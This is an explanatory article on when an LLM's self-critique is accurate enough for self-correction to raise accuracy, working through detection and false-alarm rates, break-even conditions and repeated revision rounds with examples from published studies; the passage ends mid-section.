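# How Accurate a Model's Self-Critique Must Be for Self-Correction to Help

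## What is self-correction, and what does it mean for a critic to be accurate?

In self-correction, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) answers a question, criticises its answer, and then writes a second answer that takes the criticism into account. This requires a few extra calls to the model but no retraining.

People often find a slip in a finished calculation faster than they could have done the calculation perfectly, and many developers hoped the same would be true of language models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place. The usual reply is that spotting a mistake is easier than avoiding one. Even if that is true, the criticism will sometimes be wrong, and the model may then replace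 a right answer with a wrong one, so whether self-correction helps depends heavily on how accurate the criticism is.

Suppose six people buy tickets at £14 each and use one £10 voucher for the whole order, so they owe £74. If the model first answers £94 because it added the voucher instead of subtracting it, a good critique identifies the wrong sign, and the revision gives £74. But if the model's first answer is £74, it may wrongly object in its critique that the voucher applies to every ticket, and then revise the answer to £24. The model follows the same steps in both cases, but in the second it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

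In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the three steps of self-correction initial response generation, feedback and refinement. In plainer words, these are answer, critique and revision. Their definition covers any procedure in which language models refine a language model's response during use, even if outside tools help with the critique. It excludes two related methods, taking a majority vote over several answers and generating several answers to pick the best, because neither revises an answer.

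The critic is the step that judges whether an answer is right or wrong and flags the answers it judges wrong. It may be the same model under a different prompt, a second model, or ordinary software. Some systems never write the judgement down. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-step version for logic problems and word games, in which the model reviews its earlier answer and gives a revised one, so the only sign of a judgement is whether the answer changed. For harder reasoning questions, the paper adds a written critique between the two steps.

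### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where the model relies only on its own abilities, without test results, tools, or human comments. Kamoi and colleagues add that the first answer has to draw on the same information as the revision. They object to experiments in which researchers don't tell the model to avoid harmful content until the revision stage. The second version will be better, but the late instruction explains the improvement at least as well as self-criticism does.

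Feedback is external when it comes from something other than the model, such as running a program against tests, a search engine, or a person. Its quality varies a lot. The best source is a sound verifier, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer and never rejects a right one. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) uses the program VAL in this role. VAL steps through a proposed plan and checks that every action is legal and that the plan reaches its goal. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) similarly uses an algebra library to check whether an arithmetic expression equals 24.

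Unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, are external but not sound, because wrong code can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) therefore group unit tests with language-model judges as imperfect verifiers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They reserve the term "oracle verifier" for something like a proof checker, whose approval guarantees a correct answer. This is slightly weaker than soundness as defined here, because such a checker may still fail to approve some correct answers.

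Some experiments use the answer key, rather than the model's own judgement, to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues reproduce this set-up to criticise it. The experimenter compares each answer with the known correct one and sends only wrong answers back for revision, so the score cannot fall. As Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, this procedure guarantees that no right answers are turned wrong, however poor the model's judgement. Kamoi and colleagues fairly call such set-ups unrealistic, since anyone who has the answer key has little need of the model.

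Whether self-correction is intrinsic depends on the source of the verdict, not on whether the loop stops early. The planning system of Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, stops as soon as the model judges a plan correct, and it is intrinsic because the verdict is the model's own. They also run a version that replaces the model's verdict with a validator's, to see how much a perfect critic would add.

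### The four outcomes, and the rates behind them

After one round of self-correction, a right answer has either stayed right or become wrong, and a wrong answer has either become right or stayed wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base their whole analysis in *Confidence v.s. Critique* on these four cases. Counting them separately is useful because comparing accuracy before and after shows only the net change. A net gain of five right answers can come from fixing five wrong answers and spoiling none, or from fixing 15 and spoiling ten.

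In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 are initially correct. The critic accepts some answers, which stay unchanged, and sends the rest for revision.

| First answer | Number | Critic lets it pass | Critic flags it | Flagged, right after revision | Flagged, wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 68 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

In this round, 77 right answers stay right, 3 become wrong, 8 wrong answers become right and 12 stay wrong, so the model ends with 85 right answers, up from 80. All the terms needed to analyse a round come from these counts.

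| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy (p) | share of answers that are right before any revision | 80/100 = 80% |
| Detection rate (d) | share of wrong answers that the critic flags | 12/20 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | share of right answers that the critic flags | 12/80 = 15% |
| Flag precision | share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong | 12/24 = 50% |
| Repair rate (r) | share of flagged wrong answers that the revision makes right | 8/12 = 67% |
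| Break rate (b) | share of flagged right answers that the revision makes wrong | 3/12 = 25% |
| Correction rate (c) | share of all wrong answers that end up right | 8/20 = 40% |
| Corruption rate (g) | share of all right answers that end up wrong | 3/80 = 3.75% |

The detection and false-alarm rates describe the critic, while the repair and break rates describe the revision. Separating them is useful because a false alarm does damage only if the revision then breaks a right answer. The critic in the example raised twelve false alarms, but only three right answers broke. For this reason, Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, classifies every flag by its result. He also distinguishes two results that the four outcomes combine, a revision that returns the same answer and one that replaces a wrong answer with another wrong answer. Polat, Kurban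 and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, define the same four rates, under other names, for a system that checks chemical claims against databases.

If only flagged answers change, the correction rate c is the detection rate times the repair rate (0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40), and the corruption rate g is the false-alarm rate times the break rate (0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375). When a system doesn't flag answers explicitly, we can't measure these factors separately, so we have to measure c and g directly by comparing the answers before and after self-correction. Yang and colleagues do this, reporting c as a "critique score" and 1 − g as a "confidence level."

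Published figures are either shares of all answers or rates, and the two are easy to mix up. Stav and colleagues give shares, which in the example would be 8% repaired and 3% broken. The correction and corruption rates for the same round are 40% and 3.75%, because the first counts only answers that were initially wrong and the second only those that were initially right. Dividing the repaired share by 1 − p and the broken share by p converts the shares to rates.

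None of these numbers is a constant of the model. Reitich ties correction and corruption to a complete set-up: the model and its instructions, the set of questions, the information supplied, and the rule for scoring. Flag precision is especially slippery, since it moves with base accuracy even when the critic's two rates do not move at all:

flag precision = (1 − p)d / [(1 − p)d + pf]

Even if a critic's detection rate stays at 60% and its false-alarm rate at 15%, a smaller share of its flags is correct when the model is more accurate. There are fewer wrong answers to find and more right ones to flag by mistake. If the model gets half its answers right, 80% of the flags are correct. At a base accuracy of 80%, 50% are correct, and at 95%, about 17% are.

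### Why "95% accurate" says too little

A critic's raw accuracy is the share of answers on which its verdict matches the truth. In the notation above, this is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d. If the model gets 95% of the questions right, a critic that approves every answer is 95% accurate, because d and f are both zero and the formula reduces to p. Yet no answers change.

The same score can also belong to critics that behave quite differently. On the 100 answers above, each of these three is 80% accurate.

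| Critic | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The critic in the example | 12 | 12 | 60% | 15% | 0.45 |
| Flags heavily | 20 | 20 | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |

The heavy flagger catches every error but also sends back a quarter of the right answers for needless rewriting. Whether this helps overall depends on how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones, and raw accuracy measures neither. Flag precision doesn't distinguish the last two critics either, since half of each critic's flags are correct.

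The last column holds the Youden index (J), a measure from diagnostic testing that equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is zero for a critic that guesses, however often it flags, and one for a perfect critic. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between language-model judges. In the paper's safety-testing example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and the other caught 57% with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first had a higher Youden index (0.61 against 0.49). A judge that never flagged anything would have had a raw accuracy of about 92%, higher than either.

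The index has two limits when applied to self-correction. Collot and colleagues want a judge that measures how common a behaviour is, whereas self-correction needs a critic that picks answers to rewrite. The index also gives the same weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms, although they affect different numbers of answers. In the example, one point of detection corresponds to a fifth of an answer and one point of false alarms to four fifths. A break-even threshold, the critic accuracy at which repaired and spoiled answers balance, must therefore account for p, r and b as well as d and f.

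Judging a critic's accuracy requires both its false-alarm rate and its detection rate. A fall in the false-alarm rate may mean that the critic has become better at telling right from wrong, or only that it now flags both correct and incorrect work less often. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, treat reporting the detection rate as well as the false-alarm rate as the minimum for interpreting such a change.

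### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

The original papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. For Valmeekam and colleagues, it means an invalid plan that the critic declares valid. Stroebl and colleagues use the term the same way, for wrong code that passes the tests, and so do Bohnet and colleagues. For Polat and colleagues, it means a correct claim that the checker flags. Kamoi and colleagues likewise write of "false-positive correction" when a model wrongly revises a correct answer.

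Each usage is consistent, depending on whether the critic is seen as testing for correctness or for error. But a high false-positive rate means that the critic accepts too many wrong answers in the first group of papers, and that it rejects too many right ones in the second. The meaning of "false negative" also switches, and for Stechly and colleagues it is a valid solution that the critic rejects. "Recall" varies too. Tanveer uses it for the detection rate, whereas in a paper that counts approval as the positive verdict, it is the share of right answers that the critic accepts.

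From here on, a detection is a flag on a wrong answer, a false alarm is a flag on a right answer, and a missed error is a wrong answer that the critic does not flag. We use these terms even where the original paper uses different ones.

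## How accurate must the critic be for one round of revision to help?

In the hypothetical round of 100 answers above, accuracy rose by five percentage points even though the critic missed 40% of the errors and half of its flags were mistaken. A critic this inaccurate was good enough because the model had plenty of errors to fix and the revision seldom broke a right answer. With a more accurate model, or a revision step that broke more right answers, the same critic would lower accuracy.

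### The break-even inequality

Before revision, a share 1 − p of the answers is wrong. The critic flags a fraction d of these, and the revision repairs a fraction r of the ones it flags, so the round adds (1 − p)·d·r to accuracy. The remaining share p is right. The critic flags a fraction f of these by mistake, and the revision breaks a fraction b of the ones it flags, which takes away p·f·b. So:

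change in accuracy = (1 − p)·d·r − p·f·b

In the example this is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.67 − 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.08 − 0.03. The round helps when the gain is larger than the loss, and rearranging puts the critic's two rates on one side:

d/f > [p/(1 − p)] · (b/r)

The left side, d/f, is how many times more likely the critic is to flag a wrong answer than a right one. On the right side, p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one, and b/r is the rate at which revision breaks right answers divided by the rate at which it repairs wrong ones. The critic in the example has a d/f of 4 and needs only 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. A positive Youden index guarantees only that d/f is above 1, and the required value is often much higher.

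Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that accuracy after self-correction is a weighted average of the model's "confidence level" (1 − g, weighted by p) and its "critique score" (c, weighted by 1 − p). Reitich subtracts the starting accuracy, p, to get the accounting identity, which gives the change in accuracy as (1 − p)·c − p·g. The round therefore raises accuracy when c > [p/(1 − p)]·g, the break-even condition. The identity assumes nothing about how models behave, so it holds exactly for any set of answers scored before and after the round. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng (2026) derived the same boundary independently.

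Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split c and g into the critic's part and the revision's part, which gives the d/f inequality above. Polat and colleagues derived the same four-rate formula for their chemistry checker and compared its prediction with their results. The models' molecular formulas were wrong 22% of the time, the checker caught 82% of the errors, and revision repaired 97% of those. If we ignore any right answers that revision broke, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%. They observed 4%.

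### Why accurate models are harder to improve

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at a base accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. Reitich uses the identity to reanalyze a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the published totals show only that the round repaired at most nine answers and spoiled between eight and 17.

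A model can therefore lose accuracy through revision even if it spoils a smaller share of its right answers than a model that gains. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small open model, rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo's correction and corruption rates, a model starting at 71.0% would have gained nearly five points. With Llama3-8B's rates, a model starting at 93.6% would have lost about five.

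To compare models with different initial accuracies, Yang and colleagues propose a relative self-correction score, which rescales final accuracy between a floor of p² and a ceiling of 2p − p², so that 50% means no change. These limits assume that a model's revised answer is right with probability at least p if its first answer was right, and at most p if its first answer was wrong. Llama3-8B scores 67.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 38.1%. The score is useful for ranking models, but someone deciding whether to switch self-correction on needs c, g and p.

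Solving the inequality for p gives the base accuracy above which a round starts to lose:

break-even base accuracy = c/(c + g)

The break-even base accuracy is about 91% in the 100-answer example, but it can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama3-8B on GSM8K. The break-even point was 84% when they asked the question again, and about the same when they told the model that its answer was probably correct. When they asked "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider, the model corrected slightly more errors but changed 22.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the break-even point dropped to 68%. Since the model's base accuracy is 71.0%, that change of wording turns a gain of seven points into a loss of about two.

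### The threshold as a single number

People usually want one figure for how good the critic must be. There is one if the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Call that accuracy a, so that d = a and f = 1 − a. The break-even value is then:

a* = pb / [pb + (1 − p)r]

| Base accuracy (p) | Revision breaks a third as readily as it repairs (b = r/3) | Breaks and repairs equally (b = r) | Breaks three times as readily (b = 3r) |
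|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 86.4% | 95% | 98.3% |

When b equals r, the critic has to be more accurate than the model it judges. In general, the critic's odds of being right must exceed b/r times the model's odds of being right. With b = 3r and a base accuracy of 95%, the model gets one answer in 20 wrong, and the critic can be wrong on only about one verdict in 58.

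The accuracy threshold in the top row is only 25%, worse than a coin flip, because revision does so little harm, and the model is wrong so often, that revising every answer would already help. According to Chen and colleagues, revising everything helps whenever the right side of the d/f inequality is below 1. In that region, a critic is worth using only if it does better than revising everything, not just better than no revision.

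*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) makes both comparisons for 29 open models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0% when it revised every answer. Using a trained filter to choose which answers to revise raised it only another 0.6 points, to 43.6%, so almost all of the improvement came from revision itself.

### Deciding about one flagged answer

Suppose the critic has just flagged an answer. The flag is correct with a probability equal to the flag precision, in which case the revision repairs the answer with probability r. Otherwise the answer was right, and the revision breaks it with probability b. Revising pays on average when:

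flag precision > b/(b + r)

This condition is equivalent to the d/f inequality, but it uses the critic's precision, which already accounts for base accuracy. In the 100-answer example, precision had to exceed 27%, and half of the critic's flags were correct, so revision helped.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) proves this version and tests it on Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak 2023 model that solved 27.8% of 1,319 GSM8K problems. A small classifier, which relies partly on checking the equations in the model's working, flagged 540 answers, and the model tried those problems again. Of the flagged answers, 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The new attempts repaired only 58 of the 473 wrong answers (r = 12.3%) and broke 50 of the 67 flagged answers that were right (b = 74.6%), which puts the threshold at 85.9%. The classifier's precision was less than two points above that, and the model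 solved only eight more problems overall, too few to distinguish from chance.

The critic's 88% precision is less impressive than it sounds, because 72% of the model's answers were wrong to begin with. Even so, the critic was not the main obstacle. Hegde estimates that a perfect critic with the same number of flags would have gained 66 problems, and that doubling the repair rate with the existing critic would have gained just as many. The first estimate assumes that the newly caught errors would be as easy to repair as the old ones, which may be optimistic.

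The rule can also use an estimated error rate instead of a yes-or-no flag. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule in a system that answers questions about company accounts. The system breaks each answer into the facts it must state correctly, estimates the share that the draft gets wrong, and revises only if that share exceeds damage/(recovery + damage). Recovery is the share of errors that a revision fixes, and damage is the share of correct facts that it makes wrong.

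An ordinary "check and revise" prompt recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, revision is worthwhile only for drafts that get more than 45% of their facts wrong. Guo and colleagues' system looks for specific kinds of error and limits how much of the draft the model may change. On the drafts it chose to repair, it recovered 20.3% and damaged 5.3%, which would put the threshold at about 21%. These rates are averages over several models and datasets, and the system estimates a separate threshold for each combination of model and dataset.

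### A 95% accurate critic that does harm

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and its critic flags 60% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. The critic's raw accuracy is then 95.15%, slightly higher than the model's. Suppose also that the revision is poor, repairing 30% of the flagged wrong answers and breaking 90% of the flagged right ones.

Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong and the critic flags 300 of them. It also flags 285 of the 9,500 right answers. Flag precision is 51%, while the rule requires 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Revision repairs 90 of the flagged wrong answers and breaks about 257 of the flagged right ones, so accuracy falls by about 1.7 points.

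Better detection alone would not make revision help this system. Even if the critic caught all 500 errors with the same number of false alarms, revision would repair 150 answers and break 257. Revision would help if the false-alarm rate fell from 3% to just under 1.1%, or if revision broke fewer than a third of the right answers it received. At these values, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point cancels the gain from raising the detection rate by 57 points.

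This matters because developers can usually make a critic stricter or more lenient, through the prompt or a confidence cut-off, which moves d and f together. Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured such a shift in critics that judge step-by-step reasoning. In three comparisons, detection fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points, while false alarms fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5. They found no detectable improvement in the critics' ability to tell good reasoning from bad. Still, the trade would help any system where a point of false alarms does at least half as much harm as a point of detection does good, which includes nearly every system built on an accurate model.

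Making the critic more lenient helps only up to a point, though, since a critic that flags no answers leaves accuracy unchanged. For revision to help in the 95% case, the critic must be more than 57 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. A critic that flags 60% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones is only 20 times as likely to do so. It would have to flag only the answers it is almost certain are wrong.

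### Flipping a yes/no answer

On a yes/no question, the simplest revision is to reverse every flagged answer. This repairs every flagged wrong answer and breaks every flagged right one, so r and b are both 1. The final answer is then right exactly when the critic's verdict was right, so accuracy after the round equals the critic's raw accuracy. This is the one case in which raw accuracy is the right measure of the critic, and it must exceed p for the round to help.

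That condition is hard for a model to meet when it judges its own answers, because deciding whether "yes" is the right answer is much the same task as answering the question. We have little reason to expect the model to do it better the second time.

Zhang's counts for BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages, are consistent with this. If every changed answer counts as a flag, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 35.0% of its wrong answers and 5.4% of its right ones. Olmo-3.1-32B flagged fewer of both, at 20.7% of its wrong answers and 1.4% of its right ones.

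| Model | Base accuracy | d/f needed | d/f achieved | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 85.8% | 6.1 | 14.6 | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3% | 8.4 | 6.4 | 88.2% |

Llama-3.1-70B found more of its errors than Olmo-3.1-32B did, yet it lost 1.1 points after revision while Olmo gained 1.7. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 models that Zhang ran on BoolQ. Zhang scores unreadable replies as wrong, so some of these changes may come from formatting failures rather than reversed answers.

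### Rewriting the answer

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so learning that one is wrong rules it out without revealing the right one. This makes a wrong answer harder to correct than it would be with only two options, while a right answer is still easy to replace with a wrong one.

Multiple-choice questions show how quickly this raises the threshold. Suppose a model responds to a flag by guessing at random among the other options. With four options, it repairs a wrong answer one time in three and always breaks a right one, so b = 3r, the last column of the threshold table. With K options, b/r is K − 1, even if the model guesses among all K, including its old answer. Chen and colleagues put the break rate close to 1 on open-ended tasks such as maths and code, where there are many more possible wrong answers.

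A real revision is usually better than a guess. A critique that names the mistake raises the repair rate r, and a model that rereads a sound solution may keep it even though the critic flagged it, which lowers the break rate b. The ratio b/r can therefore fall below 1, as in the 100-answer example, but it doesn't always. In Hegde's experiment, b was about six times r.

The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes an "Error Depth Hypothesis", that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow ones weaker models make. If so, a better model needs a more accurate critic both because it has fewer errors to fix and because each is harder to repair. The GSM8K results of Yang and colleagues don't show whether the hypothesis is right. Llama3-70B corrected 48.1% of its errors at a base accuracy of 90.7%, and Deepseek-67B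 only 3.7% at 82.4%, so differences between model families obscure any trend. Those figures also combine finding an error with fixing it, whereas the hypothesis concerns only the fixing.

### Drawing a fresh answer

The model can also throw away a flagged answer and solve the problem again without seeing its first attempt. This greatly lowers the threshold.

Suppose the model answers a particular question correctly with probability q, and each attempt is independent of the others. The first answer is right with probability q. A fresh answer is also right with probability q, whatever happened before, so r = q and b = 1 − q. Putting these into the formula for the change in accuracy gives:

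(1 − q)·d·q − q·f·(1 − q) = q(1 − q)(d − f)

The gain is positive whenever d exceeds f, however accurate the model already is, so any critic that is better than guessing helps. The Youden index, d − f, is now exactly the right measure of the critic. In the 95% case, the poor revision lost 1.7 points. If the same critic triggered fresh answers instead, and every question had q = 0.95, accuracy would rise by 2.7 points.

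Real question sets are less favourable, because some questions are much harder than others. If the critic has the same d and f on every question, the average gain is:

(d − f) · [p(1 − p) − variance of q]

A fresh attempt doesn't change the result on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If a model with 95% base accuracy always solves the same 95% of questions and never solves the rest, fresh attempts won't improve its accuracy. Hegde's retries were close to fresh attempts, although the model saw worked examples chosen to suit its apparent mistake. They succeeded on 12.3% of the flagged wrong answers, compared with 27.8% for first attempts overall, because the problems a model has just failed tend to be the hard ones.

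The guarantee no longer holds when the critic's quality also varies. Suppose there are 100 easy questions with q = 0.9 and 100 hard ones with q = 0.5. The critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones on the easy questions. On the hard questions, it flags right answers more often than wrong ones, 50% compared with 20%.

| Questions | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Expected repairs | Expected breaks | Net |
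|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 7.2 | 0.9 | +6.3 |
| Hard | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 5.0 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| All | 18 of 60 | 34 of 140 | 12.2 | 13.4 | −1.2 |

Overall, the critic flags 30% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones, so d is larger than f, but the round still lowers accuracy. The easy questions make the critic seem competent, but a new answer matters most on the hard questions, where a second attempt could be right or wrong.

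A loss like this can happen only if the critic is worse than guessing on some questions. Hegde found this when the model chose the wrong calculation but carried it out correctly. The critic flagged only 12% of these wrong answers, compared with 18.3% of right answers overall. All the equations were true, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

All of this applies to a single redraw, after which the system keeps the new answer. The threshold is different if the system redraws until the critic accepts an answer.

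### What the inequality assumes

The formulas require every answer to be marked right or wrong, by the same rule before and after the round. That is easy to get wrong. If the first response ends before stating an answer, an automatic marker scores it as wrong, and a second response that merely states the right answer counts as a repair. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from real changes of answer. Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but only 0.8 points came from questions where both answers were readable. Across the 12 set-ups where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting accounted for more of the change than content did.

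This is a reason to be careful with Zhang's large GSM8K gain for Llama-3.1-8B. The model started at 17.4%, while Yang and colleagues measured the older Llama3-8B at 71.0% on the same benchmark. Such a wide gap suggests that many of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers failed for reasons other than bad reasoning.

The d/f inequality also assumes that the model leaves unflagged answers unchanged. If the model edits those answers too, only Reitich's version in terms of c and g still holds.

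Rates measured on one mix of questions may not carry over to another, either. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, with one model solving each problem again after seeing another model's solution. With one pair of rates for all five levels, the formula predicted final accuracy on an even mix of the levels with an average error of about 0.8 points. On test sets from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, which fell to 3.8 when each level had its own rates.

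Break-even here assumes that one repair cancels one spoiled answer, and it ignores the extra model calls. Zhang shows how to weight harm differently. If a spoiled answer is as bad as two repairs are good, the break rate counts double. For a model that is right 75% of the time and a revision with b = r, this raises the required critic accuracy from 75% to about 86%.

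## What happens when critique and revision are repeated?

If one round of self-correction raises accuracy, a second round gains less, even if the critic and the revision work exactly as before. In the 100-answer example, the first round raised the number of right answers from 80 to 85. The second round therefore has 15 wrong answers to fix instead of 20, and 85 right answers it could make wrong instead of 80.

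### A model with two states

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turn this into a formula. They treat every answer as either right or wrong, and assume that the correction rate c and the corruption rate g stay the same in every round. If A_t is the accuracy after t rounds, and A_0 is the base accuracy p, then:

A_t = (1 − g)·A_(t−1) + c·(1 − A_(t−1))

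With α = 1 − g − c, this simplifies to A_t = c + α·A_(t−1). Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens at:

U = c/(c + g)

Subtracting U from both sides of the update gives A_t − U = α·(A_(t−1) − U). Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance to U by α, and after t rounds:

A_t = U − α^t·(U − A_0)

As the loop repeats, accuracy approaches U, and it does so faster when α is closer to zero. In the 100-answer example, c is 40% and g is 3.75%, so U is 91.4% and α is 0.5625. The table shows two models with these rates, one starting at 80% accuracy and the other at 97%.

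| Starting accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| 97% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

Both models converge to the same accuracy, because the starting accuracy appears only in the term that shrinks towards zero. Even at that limit, each further round corrects about 3.4 answers in every 100 and makes another 3.4 wrong, so a user who stopped one round later would get a different set of mistakes.

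### Why more rounds don't lower the threshold

The limit U is the break-even base accuracy for a single round, so one round helps exactly when U exceeds p. If α is positive, each round changes accuracy in the same direction as the round before, by α times as much. In that case, if the first round lowers accuracy, every later round lowers it further, so adding rounds cannot make up for a critic that is too inaccurate.

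More rounds increase the gain from a good critic. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the total gain is the first round's gain divided by c + g, or 5/0.4375 = 11.4 points in the example. The first round provides 44% of that total, and the first two together provide 68%.

The limit also shows how good the critic must be to reach a given accuracy. If only flagged answers change, the ratio of right to wrong answers at the limit is (d/f)·(r/b). In the example, this is 4/0.375, or about 10.7. With the same revision, the critic would need a d/f of about 7 to end at 95% accuracy and about 37 to end at 99%.

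All this depends on α being positive. If a model reverses its answer to every yes/no question, c and g are both 1 and α is −1, so accuracy alternates between p and 1 − p. Yang and colleagues argue that real models don't behave like this, since a model is more likely to finish with a right answer when it starts from a right one. They measured α values between 0 and 1.

### How well the formula fits

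Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, on eight datasets covering maths, code, general knowledge and reading. They measured p, c and g from a single round, used these rates to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. In each round, they showed the model its latest answer and asked the question again. The predicted curves closely matched the actual ones, and accuracy approached the limit without passing it.

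They didn't run all 64 combinations of model and dataset, because of the cost, and they judged the fit by plotting the curves together. In a more demanding test, they gave Llama3-8B sets of initial answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and had it revise them. Accuracy converged to the same value every time. Even when all the initial answers were right, the model changed enough of them to wrong ones to lower accuracy to that value.

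The formula also applies when self-correction lowers accuracy. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell each round towards a limit below its starting point. *Confidence v.s. Critique*, by the same group, reports rates for this prompt that imply an α of about 0.3 and a limit of about 68%, compared with 84% when the model is simply asked again. Accuracy should therefore fall from 71.0% to about 69% after one round and almost reach the limit after two.

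Yang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from such limits that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". The formula shows that every set-up with some corruption has a limit below 100%, but that limit depends on the model, prompt and questions used to measure the rates. Changing the prompt moved the limit by 16 points here.

### The perfect-critic case

If no right answer is ever spoiled, g is zero and the formula becomes:

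A_t = 1 − (1 − c)^t·(1 − A_0)

Accuracy then rises towards 100% for any c above zero, provided that the critic raises no false alarms and gets another chance at the errors it missed. With c still at 40% and a starting accuracy of 80%, accuracy would reach 98.4% after five rounds.

Yang and colleagues simulated this case by using the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right. Llama3-8B's accuracy followed the predicted curve and rose well above the limit it had reached when it relied on its own judgement. But in this case the formula implies that a model with a fixed chance of repairing each error will eventually repair them all, which is a very strong claim.

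A larger experiment contradicts it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six reasoning benchmarks. Each model wrote its solution as separate steps. If its answer didn't match the answer key, the model picked out the first bad step and restarted from just before it, up to ten times.

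The published scores and counts imply that the models began with a total of 2,100 wrong answers and corrected 302 of them, or 14%, at the first attempt. After ten attempts, 1,214 were still wrong, compared with about 445 if the models had corrected 14% of the remaining errors each time. On problems that needed more than one correction, the models gave the same answer twice in a row 47% of the time, although it had already been identified as wrong.

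### The errors that survive are harder

Later rounds probably repair a smaller share of errors because earlier rounds remove most of the easy ones. Suppose a perfect critic flags 100 wrong answers, half easy to fix and half hard, and each round of revision repairs 70% of the remaining easy ones and 10% of the remaining hard ones. The first round repairs 40 answers. Of the 60 still wrong, 45 are hard, so the second round repairs only 15, or 25%. After five rounds, about 30 answers are still wrong, compared with about 8 if every round had repaired 40%.

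Yang and colleagues start their derivation from a single question, where fixed rates are a reasonable assumption as long as the model sees only its latest answer. Extending the derivation to a whole dataset is harder to justify, because the mix of questions among the wrong answers can change. They checked this for Llama3-8B and found that c and g stayed nearly constant over several rounds. Their loop reconsidered every answer in each round, so some correct answers to easier questions kept becoming wrong, which probably helped keep the mix stable. This wouldn't happen with a perfect critic, because the model would never revise a correct answer.

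### Right answers that stay in the loop

Many systems stop revising an answer once the critic accepts it, so the right answers the critic evaluates in later rounds are ones it has already rejected.
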